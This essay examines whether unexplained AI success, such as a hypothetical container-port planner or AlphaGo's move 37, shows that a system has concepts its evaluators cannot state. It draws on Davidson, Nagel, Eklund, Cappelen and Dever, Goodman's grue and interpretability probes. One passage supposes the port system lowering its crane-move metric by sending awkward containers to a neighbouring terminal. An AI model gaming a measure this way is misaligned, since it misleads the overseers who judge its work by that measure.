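# Whether competent AI behaviour can show that a system has concepts its evaluators cannot state

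## What it means to have a concept that no evaluator can state

Some AI systems achieve results that people can check but whose methods they cannot explain. Specialists can confirm that a chess program won, or that a delivery plan saved fuel, without being able to say what the good choices have in common. One explanation is that the system has an unstated concept, meaning one that its evaluators (the people who judge what it can do and what explains it) cannot at present define in words. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about when the facts support that explanation, partly because they mean different things by "concept" and partly because the same success usually has more ordinary explanations.

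Suppose a container port uses a system to decide where in the yard each arriving container goes. Over a year, the number of times a crane has to move one container to reach another falls by half. Planners with decades of experience in the yard review the placements. Some look ordinary and others look like mistakes, but the apparent mistakes keep turning out well ten days later. The planners try to write rules using weight, destination, pick-up date and customs status, but none of the rules predicts where the system will put the next container.

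### Three accounts of a concept

On the most permissive account, a concept is an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the example of the concept CAT, which might just be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. The philosopher Michael Dummett defended this view with a regress argument. If we explained the concept as a symbol in the head that stands for cats, we would still have to explain what it is to associate that symbol with cats.

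If concepts are abilities, behaviour can show nearly everything about whether a system has one. A system that treats certain containers alike, even in yards that were not in its training data, has the concept because having it consists in doing that. But this makes it too easy to credit a system with a concept. Every successful system can pick good placements, and "good placement" is a phrase planners already use. Saying that a system has a concept is informative only if someone can identify a grouping that comes between the system's input and its success. Critics also object that the ability view explains little about mental processes. This matters here because the view can't distinguish a real grasp of something from a huge table of memorised answers in the cases the table covers.

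Cognitive scientists mostly take a concept to be an internal representation. The concept of a cat, for example, is something in the head that stands for cats and helps to cause thoughts and behaviour about them. On this view, behaviour is evidence of the representation, but the representation might be absent. Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess computer that can sensibly be described as thinking that it is good to get the queen out early, even though its programmers know that it contains no representation with that content. Dennett meant this as an objection to the representational view, but it is also a reason for evaluators to be cautious. Even if the planners found a phrase that predicted every placement, nothing inside the system would have to correspond to it.

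Researchers look for the counterparts of concepts in language models among what they call features. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a feature as a dimension along which a model learns to distinguish inputs because doing so helps with its task. They argue that features serve some of the same functions as human concepts, since very different descriptions of a thing can activate a single feature inside the model.

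The strictest account of having a concept is the generality constraint, from the philosopher Gareth Evans's posthumous 1982 book *The Varieties of Reference*. It holds that a thinker who can think that an object has one property must also be able to think that it has any other property of which the thinker has a conception. For example, someone who can think that John is happy can also think that John is sad and, by the same reasoning, that Harry is happy. Not everyone accepts the constraint at full strength. *The generality of particular thought* contains objections to two arguments for it and a new argument for a weaker version.

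The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes recombination in its definition of a concept, so the ability to categorise things is not enough to show that someone has a concept. English speakers hear a sharp categorical difference between /r/ and /l/, but they may do this without any representation they can use in deliberate thought, and therefore without a concept. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, adds that concepts matter as much for working out what to do when no current stimulus prompts the thought as for categorising.

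To meet a standard like this, the port's system would have to use its grouping outside the job where it learned it, for example to schedule crane repairs or to pick out the containers in the group that are also refrigerated. A system that outputs only yard positions has hardly any occasion to do this, so its good year and its failure to recombine anything are both weak evidence about whether it has a concept in Evans's sense.

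One workable definition of a concept is a reusable way of grouping or assessing cases that guides action and carries over to new cases. This requires more than correctly sorting the cases already tested, but it does not require free recombination. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which studies the chess program AlphaZero, gives a similar definition of a concept as a minimal unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help it solve a task. Researchers who study animals often apply a similar standard when they ask whether responses generalise at the level of a category.

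A concept can carry over to a greater or lesser extent, though. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the vision systems of the time could label a photograph of the Golden Gate as a bridge, while people easily extend the concept to the bridge of a song, a bridge loan and bridging the gender gap. A grouping that still works at a second port has carried over only a little way by comparison. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues for treating possession of a concept as a matter of degree, using a measure drawn from information theory. For the port's system, it seems easier to answer how far it has a concept than whether it has one.

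### Four senses of "cannot state"

"Cannot state" is as loose as "concept". In the mildest case, the evaluators only lack a word. People have concepts they have no word for, and they make up new categories as they need them. For example, someone moving house starts to think about "things to sell at a garage sale". If the planners noticed that the system keeps apart containers that two trucks will collect in the same hour, they could coin a term for this and state the concept.

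Other concepts are hard to define but can be conveyed through examples, as is normal for human concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are few successful definitions and probably no uncontroversial ones. Philosophers still have no agreed definition of knowledge, decades after Edmund Gettier challenged the traditional one, justified true belief, in 1963. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) gives the example of a speaker telling a listener who has never seen an avocado that avocados are edible. The speaker doesn't need to list every avocado, because a few examples or typical features let the listener reconstruct the concept's boundary well enough. So if the planners can show a colleague twenty containers and the colleague then sorts the twenty-first correctly, the planners' lack of a definition is not unusual.

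A harder case is a concept that humans could learn to use but not explain. After a year working beside the system, a planner might place containers as well as it does but be unable to explain how, so a newcomer would need the same year of experience. Similarly, most people can reliably tell /r/ from /l/ but cannot describe the difference.

Finally, there may be concepts that humans could not learn at all. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke identifies a concept by the conditions a thinker must meet to possess it, and he sees no difficulty in conditions that no human will ever meet, whether because of intellectual limits or because the sun destroys the species first. Defenders of the representational view can also accept such concepts, since a type of representation may exist before any mind contains an instance of it. Evidence for an unlearnable concept is harder to get, because a failed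 lesson looks the same whether the concept is out of reach or the teaching was bad. Some concepts that look unlearnable may only need a lot of explanation. Hu gives the example of explaining "horse" to a culture with no horses, which takes a great deal of anatomy, behaviour and contrast with other animals but can succeed.

### Three questions in one claim

Anyone who claims that the port's system has an unstated concept is making three claims: that the system has some concept here, that it is a particular concept, and that it is new to humans. Support for one claim is easily mistaken for support for the others.

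Evaluators can show that a concept exists without being able to state it. The planners, for example, could establish that something carries over from yard to yard without knowing what it is.

Establishing which concept a feature represents takes more evidence than finding things it responds to. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. These responses would also fit a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general, so the researchers checked that only this bridge produced the strongest responses. They then amplified the feature, and the model named the Golden Gate Bridge when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

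These checks worked because the researchers knew what the Golden Gate Bridge is, and so knew which near misses to try. Nobody has a list of near misses for an unstated concept. Errors are also ambiguous. Philosophers of language often hold that people can be badly wrong about what their own concept refers to, like the patient who thinks arthritis can occur in muscles. When one of the port's placements goes wrong, the system may have misapplied its concept or correctly applied a slightly different one, and the record of placements is not enough to tell which.

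Schut and colleagues describe human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping regions, and look for new concepts in the part that only the machine knows. Nothing in training forces a network's features to match human concepts, and Beckmann and Queloz expect that some will not. But a concept is not necessarily new just because an evaluator fails to recognise it, since other experts, such as planners at another port, may already have a name for it.

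### Four rival explanations

The port's record has at least four explanations that involve no unstated concept.

| Rival explanation | How it would produce the port's record |
|---|---|
| Stored answers | This year's ships resemble ships in the training records, and the system repeats the layouts that worked for them. |
| Search | For each free spot the system simulates thousands of unloading sequences, then takes the spot with the best outcome. |
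| Familiar concepts newly combined | The system uses weight, destination and pick-up date, in proportions that no planner ever tried. |
| A proxy | The system goes by the serial numbers of one shipping line, whose trucks happen to come early. |

Evidence supports an unstated concept only to the extent that it rules out rival explanations. A second good year with the same ships and customers rules out none of them, even if the figures are impressive.

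Stored answers are the easiest to test for, at least when evaluators know what was in the training data. Networks sometimes move from memorising to something more general, a change researchers call grokking. A network may do well on its training examples and badly on everything else for a long time, then improve suddenly on unseen examples. Its internal complexity falls at the same time, which suggests, as Beckmann and Queloz explain, that the network has replaced its memorised cases with a simpler representation of what governs them. Because a network can score well on its training data both before and after the change, evaluators need new cases to tell the two states apart.

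The rival explanation that probably gets the least attention is that the system uses familiar concepts in a new arrangement. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that humans do not yet have. They set computing power aside and, for simplicity, call both of the others "super-human knowledge". This is reasonable if the aim is to teach grandmasters something useful. But superhuman knowledge in this sense could consist of old concepts arranged in a new way, so finding it does not by itself establish that the system has a new concept.

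A proxy is a cue that gives the right answer in the cases tested and fails outside them. The system that relies on serial numbers performs well until the shipping line changes its haulier. In 2021 Mitchell described AI systems that often struggled outside their training conditions and made errors no human would make. Such failures tend to reveal reliance on a proxy. The boundary between proxies and concepts is blurry, because a proxy also groups cases, and every human concept fails in some cases. Evaluators can change the conditions so that the suspected cue no longer accompanies the real cause. Moving the test to a new yard that serves the same shipping line would not achieve this, because the proxy would still work there.

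### Networks, search and probes

Search and concepts can also work together in one system. Explaining how requires a few definitions. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the next. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve the outputs. Activations are the numbers the network computes between receiving an input and producing its output, so they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A network's features are stored in its weights and can be observed in its activations.

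A policy network takes a position in a game and gives each legal move a probability, which is higher for more promising moves. A value network takes a position and returns one number, an estimate of how well the player to move will do. AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself, has a single network with both outputs.

The program looks ahead using tree search. From the current position it tries a move, then a reply, then a reply to that, building a tree of possible continuations. The policy output directs the search towards plausible moves. Where a branch stops, the value output evaluates the position, so the program does not have to play the game to its end. The program passes each evaluation back up the branch to update its estimate of the first move. After many rounds, it plays the move that the search visited most often.

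Early chess engines combined human knowledge with the capacity to examine far more variations than any human player, so a startling move from one of them can be explained without an unstated concept. With AlphaZero, evaluators can turn the search off and see which move the network rates highest. If it is still the startling move, calculation at that moment does not explain the choice, but earlier calculation might. Training pushes the policy output towards the moves that search favoured, so the weights come to contain the results of many past searches. Those results could take the form of stored answers just as well as of a concept.

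A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether those activations carry some piece of information. For example, to test whether a chess network represents that a king is in check, researchers label thousands of positions yes or no and record the activations **a** that each position produces at one layer. Then they fit a list of numbers **w** and a constant *b* so that **w**·**a** + *b* is positive for yes and negative for no. If the formula also works on positions it was not fitted to, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, although the network may not use it. The list **w** defines a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call it a concept vector when they take it to stand for one concept. Schut and colleagues assume that concepts lie along such directions. They call this a strong assumption and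 accept that they may miss concepts that take some other form.

An ordinary probe needs labels from people. People can easily label chess positions for check, and they can also label examples of any concept they recognise but can't define. If nobody can recognise the examples, researchers have to use the system's own choices to find the direction that represents the concept.

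## Philosophical arguments about recognising a concept we cannot translate

When nobody recognises the examples of a concept, evaluators have to decide that a system's choices express a concept before they know which one. There is a philosophical argument that they can never do this, based on the claim that we recognise thought only by interpreting it in terms we already have. If that is right, nothing could count as evidence of a concept we can't translate.

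### Davidson's argument from translation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson's argument about languages is directed against the idea of a conceptual scheme, a system of categories through which a person or culture organises experience. Some thinkers had suggested that two schemes might differ so much that beliefs in one have no counterparts in the other. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) observed that people who claim this tend to undermine themselves. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", but then used English to explain what his sample Hopi sentences meant.

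Davidson's own argument has four steps:

1. Conceptual schemes go with languages. Speakers of different languages can share a scheme if someone could translate one language into the other, so a scheme wholly different from ours would belong to a language we cannot translate.
2. Speaking a language takes a great many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions. A person who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present himself as believing exactly that.
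3. We cannot credit speakers with beliefs as fine as these unless we can translate their words into ours.
4. So any evidence that we cannot translate an activity at all is equally evidence that the activity is not speech, and we never have grounds for saying that someone has a wholly different scheme.

The argument also applies to systems that don't speak, such as one that places containers or plays chess. To see such a system's behaviour as thoughtful, we would have to say what it believes and what it is trying to do, and we can only say that in our own words.

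Davidson admitted that step 4 would convince nobody as a bare stipulation, since it comes close to defining a language as something we can translate. He therefore spent much of the paper on the objection that we might recognise a language by how it relates to the world, and only afterwards find that we can't translate it. He considered two such relations. The first is that a language organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and if a language picks out the same shirts and shoes as ours, we can start to translate it. The second is that a language, or the theory its speakers hold, fits the evidence. Davidson argued that fitting all possible evidence amounts to being true, so an alien scheme would be one that is largely true but untranslatable. He thought that we cannot understand truth in a foreign language apart from translation. Here he relied on the logician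 Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the right-hand side translates the quoted sentence.

Intermediaries don't help either. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, which we can't. We know that they are translating Plutonian only through our interpretation of what they tell us in Saturnian, and Davidson thought we should then start to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian. An evaluator who asks a language model what concepts another system has is in a similar position.

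Davidson adapted W. V. O. Quine's method of radical translation to explain how an interpreter could begin on an unknown language, with no dictionary and no language in common with the speakers. The interpreter sees which sentences the speakers accept as true, and in what circumstances. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and says "Look at that handsome yawl", he may have mistaken one kind of two-masted boat for another, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. Good eyesight and a clear view make the second explanation more likely. With a wholly unknown language, the interpreter can get started only by assuming that the speakers are right about most things. Davidson called this charity and considered it necessary, because there are no mistakes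 to find until the interpreter has matched up most of the sentences.

### Total and local failures of translation

Davidson denied that we could ever be in a position to judge that others have concepts *radically* different from our own, but he accepted that one language may contain a simple predicate that no predicate of another language matches. On his account, we can discover such a mismatch only if both languages are about the same objects and most of the translation succeeds, because the successes make the failure intelligible.

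The port example fits this description well. The planners and the system deal with the same containers, ships, cranes and pick-up times. The planners know what the system is supposed to achieve and can say exactly where it put each container. They lack only one grouping. By Davidson's own standards that is a local failure of translation, so his argument, even if sound, does not rule out the kind of unstated concepts most evaluators have in mind. It does count against the broader claim that a system has an entirely alien way of thinking, because that claim could not be tested without a shared background.

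Davidson's argument also casts doubt on the narrower claim that a concept is new. He held that no general principle or appeal to evidence can force us to attribute a difference to someone's concepts rather than their beliefs. Suppose the system puts a heavy container on top of a light one, which no planner would do. We could say that it groups containers by something other than weight. We could also say that it uses weight, pick-up date and destination just as the planners do, but has a better estimate of when the heavy container will leave. The second description is the rival explanation, that the system combines familiar concepts in a new way. If Davidson is right, there may sometimes be no fact about which description is correct, only about which is more convenient. That seems too pessimistic when evaluators can inspect the system's internal workings, which Davidson's interpreter could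 not do.

### People who never pass a mental age of nine

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel attacked the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of, and he named Davidson among its supporters. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reconstructs his argument. Nagel asks us to imagine people whose mental age never passes nine. They will never understand some truths, such as much of mathematics, because they can't acquire the concepts. He then asks us to imagine other people who are as far above us as we are above the nine-year-olds. If the nine-year-olds would be wrong to insist that nothing lies beyond their concepts, it is hard to see why we would be right to insist that nothing lies beyond ours.

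Edward finds this reply unconvincing because it explains why we are inclined to believe in concepts beyond our reach but does not address Davidson's reasons for resisting that inclination. He compares it to a case against determinism that only explains why people believe in free will. He also doubts that Davidson held the view Nagel attributes to him. Davidson's claim was about what one language can state and another cannot, and a limit on what exists does not follow from that without further argument.

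The story is also hard to use as a guide to evidence because Nagel tells it from the side of the adults, who already know what the nine-year-olds are missing. Evaluators of a superhuman system are in the position of the nine-year-olds. The nine-year-olds might notice that adults who have never met agree about difficult sums, and that the bridges those adults design stay up. This would be good evidence that adults can do something the nine-year-olds can't, but the nine-year-olds still couldn't tell whether the adults have a new concept or just do ordinary arithmetic very fast.

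Edward illustrates the second possibility with an example, although he uses it for a different purpose. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves and show how on the board, but the child can't follow. Further tests suggest that the child will only ever follow simpler cases. Yet the child has every concept the explanation uses, including king, move and checkmate. So a system's reasons can be permanently beyond its evaluators even if the system has no concept that they lack. Most people would be similarly unable to follow a long search through ordinary chess moves or a long calculation about unloading sequences at the port.

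### Two replies about AI

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever answer Davidson with AI systems in mind. They use the term "alien content" for content that humans do not or cannot express. They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media posts and traffic data. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to several hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of it. The factor may be a disease that nobody has named. It may also cut across categories such as disease and violence, in which case the researchers would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

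Cappelen and Dever's first reply to Davidson is that radical translation may fail to produce a translation. We might recognise an activity as intelligent, and see that it consists in classifying objects, but find that none of our own categories groups those objects in the same way. This reply works against someone who thinks radical translation always succeeds. But Davidson had already allowed for mismatched predicates against a shared background, and the reply seems to assume such a background, since we have somehow worked out that the activity is classification and what it classifies. Cappelen and Dever also describe the activity as guided by beliefs and desires, and Davidson would ask how we found out which beliefs and desires these are.

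They consider their second reply more important. Depending on the version, radical translation needs beliefs and desires, rational action or knowledge to work on, and current AI systems may have none of these. Cappelen and Dever had already said in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that such systems arguably lack beliefs, desires, hopes and fears. If so, our failure to translate a system shows only that we used a method designed for creatures like ourselves.

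A follower of Davidson can reply that a system without beliefs has no thoughts, so the method was right to find nothing. Davidson took a similar line on animals without language. How much this matters depends on what evaluators mean by a concept. A system without thoughts can't meet Evans's generality constraint, which is about what a thinker can think. But a system without beliefs could still have a reusable way of grouping cases that guides its actions. Cappelen and Dever's second reply therefore protects the modest claim that a system has concepts in this looser sense, at the expense of the ambitious claim that its concepts meet Evans's constraint.

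### What a goal set by humans can show

People build AI systems for a purpose, even if the systems themselves want nothing. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this may allow something like radical translation, in which we interpret a system in light of its relation to our purposes. The clearest case is chess, where evaluators know what winning is because people made the rules. They can test whether a program's puzzling moves help it win by replacing some of them with moves a grandmaster prefers and seeing whether the program does worse. To this extent, evaluators can recognise purpose in a system without translating how it achieves that purpose, since the test doesn't require them to describe what the puzzling moves have in common.

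Showing that behaviour serves a purpose answers the worry that untranslated behaviour might be noise, but it does little to rule out the rival explanations. A program that looks up its moves in a table of solved endgames also plays in a way that serves winning, and so does a program that relies on search alone. A concept would have to be a particular part of what produces the play, and the purpose of the play as a whole does not show that such a part exists.

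The system's choices may also serve a different goal from the one people set. Suppose the port's system can lower the number of crane moves by sending awkward containers to a neighbouring terminal. Planners who assume the system is trying to stack containers well will misread those decisions. The number of crane moves per year is only a rough measure of what the port wants, whereas a win in chess is hard to fake in this way.

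### Whether something represents and whether it is alien

If we don't require that a system's content be translatable, we need another way to exclude things that obviously have no content. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex replies that these are human ways of having content, and that rocks have it through the position of their quartz crystals. Alex then has to explain how the position of crystals could give a rock content. Cappelen and Dever compare the case with a recession. A society without money or banks could have a recession if barter slowed down. Everybody's needing a haircut would not be a recession, because a recession is a decline in economic activity. Similarly, someone who attributes alien content to a system has to explain what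 function that content serves.

A purpose set by people can help to meet that demand. Cappelen and Dever imagine an obscure AI system that guides the global economy and learns by playing simulation games. Someone proposes that its outputs have strange contents, namely probability distributions over sets of strategies for playing certain games. We can take the proposal seriously because those contents would help to make sense of how well the system guides the economy, which is the job we assess it on. We have no comparable reason to attribute contents to the rock.

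In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund separates two easily confused questions. The representation issue is whether something is a system of representations. The alienness issue is whether a system of representations differs deeply from ours. Strangeness alone is poor evidence on either question. The pet rock is not a system of representations, and a concept vector from the port's system might represent something without being alien, if it stood for containers that customs officers are likely to hold.

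Eklund also distinguishes three grades of alienness. In the mildest, a language has predicates that seem bizarre to us and that we might never learn in practice, but each still applies to some things and not to others. In the next, sentences are true or false, but their parts are not names, predicates or anything else in our grammar. In the most extreme, the language has no sentences with truth conditions, and its nearest equivalent to a sentence might express something like a constraint on probabilities. Eklund reserves the word "alien" for the last two. Mahant (2025), in *Alien Structure*, a review of Eklund's book of the same name, draws a similar line between the unfamiliar, which people can examine and get used to, and the alien, which they lack the concepts and language to describe.

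When people talk about an AI system's unstated concepts, they mostly mean concepts of the mildest grade. The port's grouping applies to some containers and not to others, so the planners at least know what kind of thing they are looking for and might learn it from examples. They would have much less to guide them with a system like the map-maker that Cappelen and Dever imagine. It redesigns its own methods until its maps mix spatial, temporal and political relations in a single scheme, and people may no longer recognise them as maps.

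A language can look more or less alien than it is. One in which two names make a complete sentence looks alien, but "Socrates Plato" might just mean, by convention, that Socrates is Plato. A language model's ordinary English might have an unfamiliar structure, because the model learned through general mechanisms rather than the specialised language faculty that linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition attribute to humans. Eklund offers this as speculation and lists several problems with it. His belief that alien languages are possible rests mainly on asking "why not?" and rejecting the arguments against them. That is a fair way to defend a possibility, but it gives evaluators no evidence about any particular system.

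### Bridging, integration and "gloobish"

Cappelen and Dever describe two ways of dealing with a system whose content we cannot translate. One is bridging, in which we look for content of our own that corresponds closely enough. Similar content may suffice, as it often does when two people understand a name in slightly different ways. Or our content may be part of the system's content, much as a verbal description captures some of what a painting shows. If neither holds, we can match contents by the role they play. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they don't mean the same thing, but someone who took every "ouch" as a report would still understand a good deal.

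The port's planners could approximate the system's concept with the phrase "likely to block a truck within two days". If the phrase predicted nine in ten of the system's placements, it would be useful for training staff and spotting mistakes. But the remaining tenth, like any apparent error, wouldn't show whether the phrase or the system was wrong.

The other option is integration, in which we add the system's content to our own language. The simplest way to do this is to defer to the system. Cappelen and Dever illustrate two kinds of deference with an invented word, "gloobish". In semantic deference, the deference is part of the meaning, so to call a container gloobish is to say that it has whatever feature makes the system flash a red light. Under metasemantic deference, the system only helps to fix what the word means, so if that feature is in fact P, "gloobish" just means P, with no reference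 to the system or its light.

Semantic and metasemantic deference differ on what determines whether a container would still have been gloobish if engineers had trained the system to pick out something else. Under semantic deference, this depends on what would have made the light flash, whereas under metasemantic deference it depends only on whether the container would still have had P.

Semantic deference is easy to arrange but gives us very little. Cappelen and Dever point out that anyone can stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. For a person who knows no Greek, this is no more useful than quoting the Greek. Metasemantic deference would make the content ours, but it's unclear how to achieve it. Deferring to someone may involve thinking that they know more about the subject, and an AI system may not know anything. Human deference may also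 be the wrong way to acquire meaning from something that isn't human. People might acquire the system's contents by working with it for long enough if those contents depend on causal interaction, but they may not be able to acquire them at all if the contents depend on conventions of truthfulness and trust.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, discusses whether we can grasp a concept just by naming it, a move called "piggybacking". Someone who hears angels use the word "flurg" stipulates that F will refer to whatever the angels refer to with "flurg", if it refers to anything. Similarly, we can call the unknown man who robbed the grocery store "Pete the Robber" and start talking about him. Eklund accepts that F might refer to what the angels refer to, but denies that F would represent it in the same way as their word does. Richardson thinks that further stipulations could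 close that gap, for instance by giving F the same logical form as the angels' word, although he grants that they may be hard or impossible to carry out in practice.

In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson thinks that people could understand alien words indirectly but probably not directly. Understanding a word indirectly means knowing that it means a certain thing, while understanding it directly means having the content itself in mind when you hear it.

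A planner who has the word "gloobish" can point to a gloobish container, count how many arrived this week and discover that they tend to leave early. This is some progress, because research can begin with a name and a way of finding instances. But if someone disconnects the light, the planner can't sort any new containers. If the system has a concept, the planner has been using it only by reading the system's verdicts.

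Richardson's proviso, "if it refers at all", also matters more for AI systems than for angels. The light might flash for four hundred memorised containers that have nothing in common. "Gloobish" would then stand for a list, and the planners could use it for months without noticing. Coining a word is therefore no evidence that it names a concept, and the same is true of the words researchers coin for concepts inside language models.

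### Green, grue and a finite record

Even a bridge that matches every past case may fail on the next one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue" to make a point of this kind. As Eklund states it, something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future time *t*, or blue and not observed before *t*.

Suppose that a machine sorts stones into two bins. By midnight on 31 December it has sorted 1,000 stones, putting every green one on the left and every blue one on the right. Let *t* be that midnight, and consider two hypotheses about what guides the machine:

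- GREEN: a stone goes left if it is green, and right otherwise.
- GRUE: a stone goes left if it is grue, and right otherwise.

The machine examined all 1,000 stones before *t*. For those stones the second half of the definition never comes into play, so the grue ones are exactly the green ones, and both hypotheses predict every placement. Each gives the record a probability of 1. Bayes' rule then says

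P(GREEN | record) / P(GRUE | record) = (1/1) × P(GREEN) / P(GRUE).

If an evaluator starts out thinking GREEN a thousand times more likely than GRUE, no number of correct sortings before midnight will change that ratio. But the first new green stone sorted after midnight will distinguish the two hypotheses, because it goes left under GREEN and right under GRUE.

So observing more behaviour helps only if it includes cases for which the hypotheses predict different results. Even then, it cannot rule out every alternative, because anyone can define a new version of grue with a later *t* that fits the longer record. A machine is unlikely to change its sorting at midnight, but the serial-number proxy at the port has the same structure, since two properties coincided in every case that anyone checked. The planners can think of serial numbers and test for them, but evaluators have no list of near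 misses to try for a concept they cannot state. They might do better to train several systems on the same records and look for containers that those systems treat differently.

Simplicity does not give us a quick way to dismiss GRUE, because how simple a predicate looks depends on the vocabulary we start from. Davidson included simplicity among the limits on charity, and Eklund notes that "grue" seems inherently disjunctive, or either-or by nature. But let "bleen" apply to things that are blue and observed before *t*, or green and not observed before *t*. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue and observed before *t*, or bleen and not observed before *t*", so to that person "green" would be the disjunctive word.

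With a machine, it is better to ask how complicated the rule is for that machine. If it receives only the colour of each stone, and nothing that changes with the date, such as a clock reading, it can't follow GRUE, whatever vocabulary we prefer. Evaluators can exclude many hypotheses this way just by checking the system's inputs. But they shouldn't reject a hypothesis because it takes a long sentence to state in English, since an unstated concept might well take a very long one.

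Causal history can also favour one hypothesis over another. Cappelen and Dever's book describes an imaginary credit-scoring network called SmartCredit. Its designers train it on millions of old cases until its scores come close to those of human credit assessors. With different training data, the same initial program could have ended up judging people's political affiliation or favourite films. It is therefore natural to say that the network's training makes its output about credit. Similarly, if people trained the stone-sorting machine by rewarding it whenever a green stone went left, and would have kept doing so after midnight, its history favours GREEN.

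History is less help with a program that learned by playing against itself, because no teacher had a concept in mind. Wins and losses shaped its weights, and the rules of chess don't depend on dates, so a grouping like grue would not have helped it win. But suppose that every trapped knight in its training games stood on the edge of the board. Grouping knights by whether they were trapped would have led to the same results as grouping them by whether they were on the edge, so the results would not favour either grouping.

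It is also questionable whether a system's history can settle the matter. Eklund discusses Swampman, a creature Davidson imagined in a later paper, who comes into existence by chance, with no past, and matches a human being molecule for molecule. Swampman still seems to have thoughts, which is a problem for theories that make evolutionary history necessary for thought. A network whose weights came about by accident would raise the same problem, since it would sort the next stone exactly as a trained network with the same weights would. If history helps to determine what a system's states are about, as Cappelen and Dever's approach implies, the two networks could differ in content while behaving identically. But for an evaluator who wants to know which rule the machine will follow after midnight, training history is only indirect evidence, and seeing how the machine sorts a single new green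 stone would be stronger evidence.

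## Observing unexplained success in Go, chess endgames and mathematics

Evaluators can rarely choose a system's next test case. More often, the system succeeds in a way nobody expected, and experts try to explain it afterwards. The best-known example is a move in the board game Go.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against the South Korean professional Lee Sedol and won four. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In game two, AlphaGo played move 37 as a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Shoulder hits are a familiar technique, but Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the edge, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth. Traditional teaching held that pressing from there gives the opponent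 too much territory along the side.

Professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Bailey notes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that Lee spent fifteen minutes on his reply. Lee later said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until this move persuaded him it was creative. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers, was also puzzled, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked together with the eighteen black stones already on the board. So a human could explain the move, at least in part, on the day it was played.

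Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves, had first learned by predicting the moves of strong human players, so it could estimate how often such a player would choose a given point. The figure measures how unexpected the move was, not how good it was or what kind of thinking it needed. If 200 of the empty points each had a 1 in 10,000 chance on every turn, a player would choose one of them 2 per cent of the time, or about twice in a hundred moves. Most of those moves would be bad, so move 37 was remarkable for being good as well as improbable.

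The low figure is also a clue to where the move came from. In the version of AlphaGo that DeepMind had published that January, the network trained on human games guided the search. Without search, such a network would have ranked move 37 far down its list, so AlphaGo must have come to prefer the move by following its consequences and evaluating the resulting positions. That favours search as the explanation, although the value network, which did the evaluating, could have contained something new.

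In a later account, Google DeepMind calls the move decisive because the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it about a hundred moves later, and treats this as foresight. The outcome does not establish foresight, because both players chose those hundred moves with the stone already on the board, and AlphaGo could have steered the fighting towards it without having foreseen any of those moves. Bailey also notes that chance entered AlphaGo's training and play in several places. If the program would have played elsewhere on another run, the move is poor evidence of a stable way of grouping positions.

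Human players did learn something from AlphaGo's move. In a comment on Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui says that no experienced player would have made it, and credits AlphaGo's style with freeing people from tradition. But players may have learned only that a technique they already knew works farther from the edge of the board than their teachers thought.

### Move 78

Three days later Lee won game four. AlphaGo was ahead when Lee, playing white, wedged a stone between two black ones in the centre at move 78. Many professionals called the move divine. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake, and that its estimate of its chances of winning fell only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several moves that looked pointless to the commentators, and it resigned after Lee's move 180.

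Google's estimate of the chance that a human would play move 78 was also 1 in 10,000, yet a human played it, using human concepts. The identical figures are a good reason not to treat improbability as a sign of nonhuman thinking. A model of human play can assign a tiny probability to a move because it draws on a concept humans lack, or only because it is hard for humans to find.

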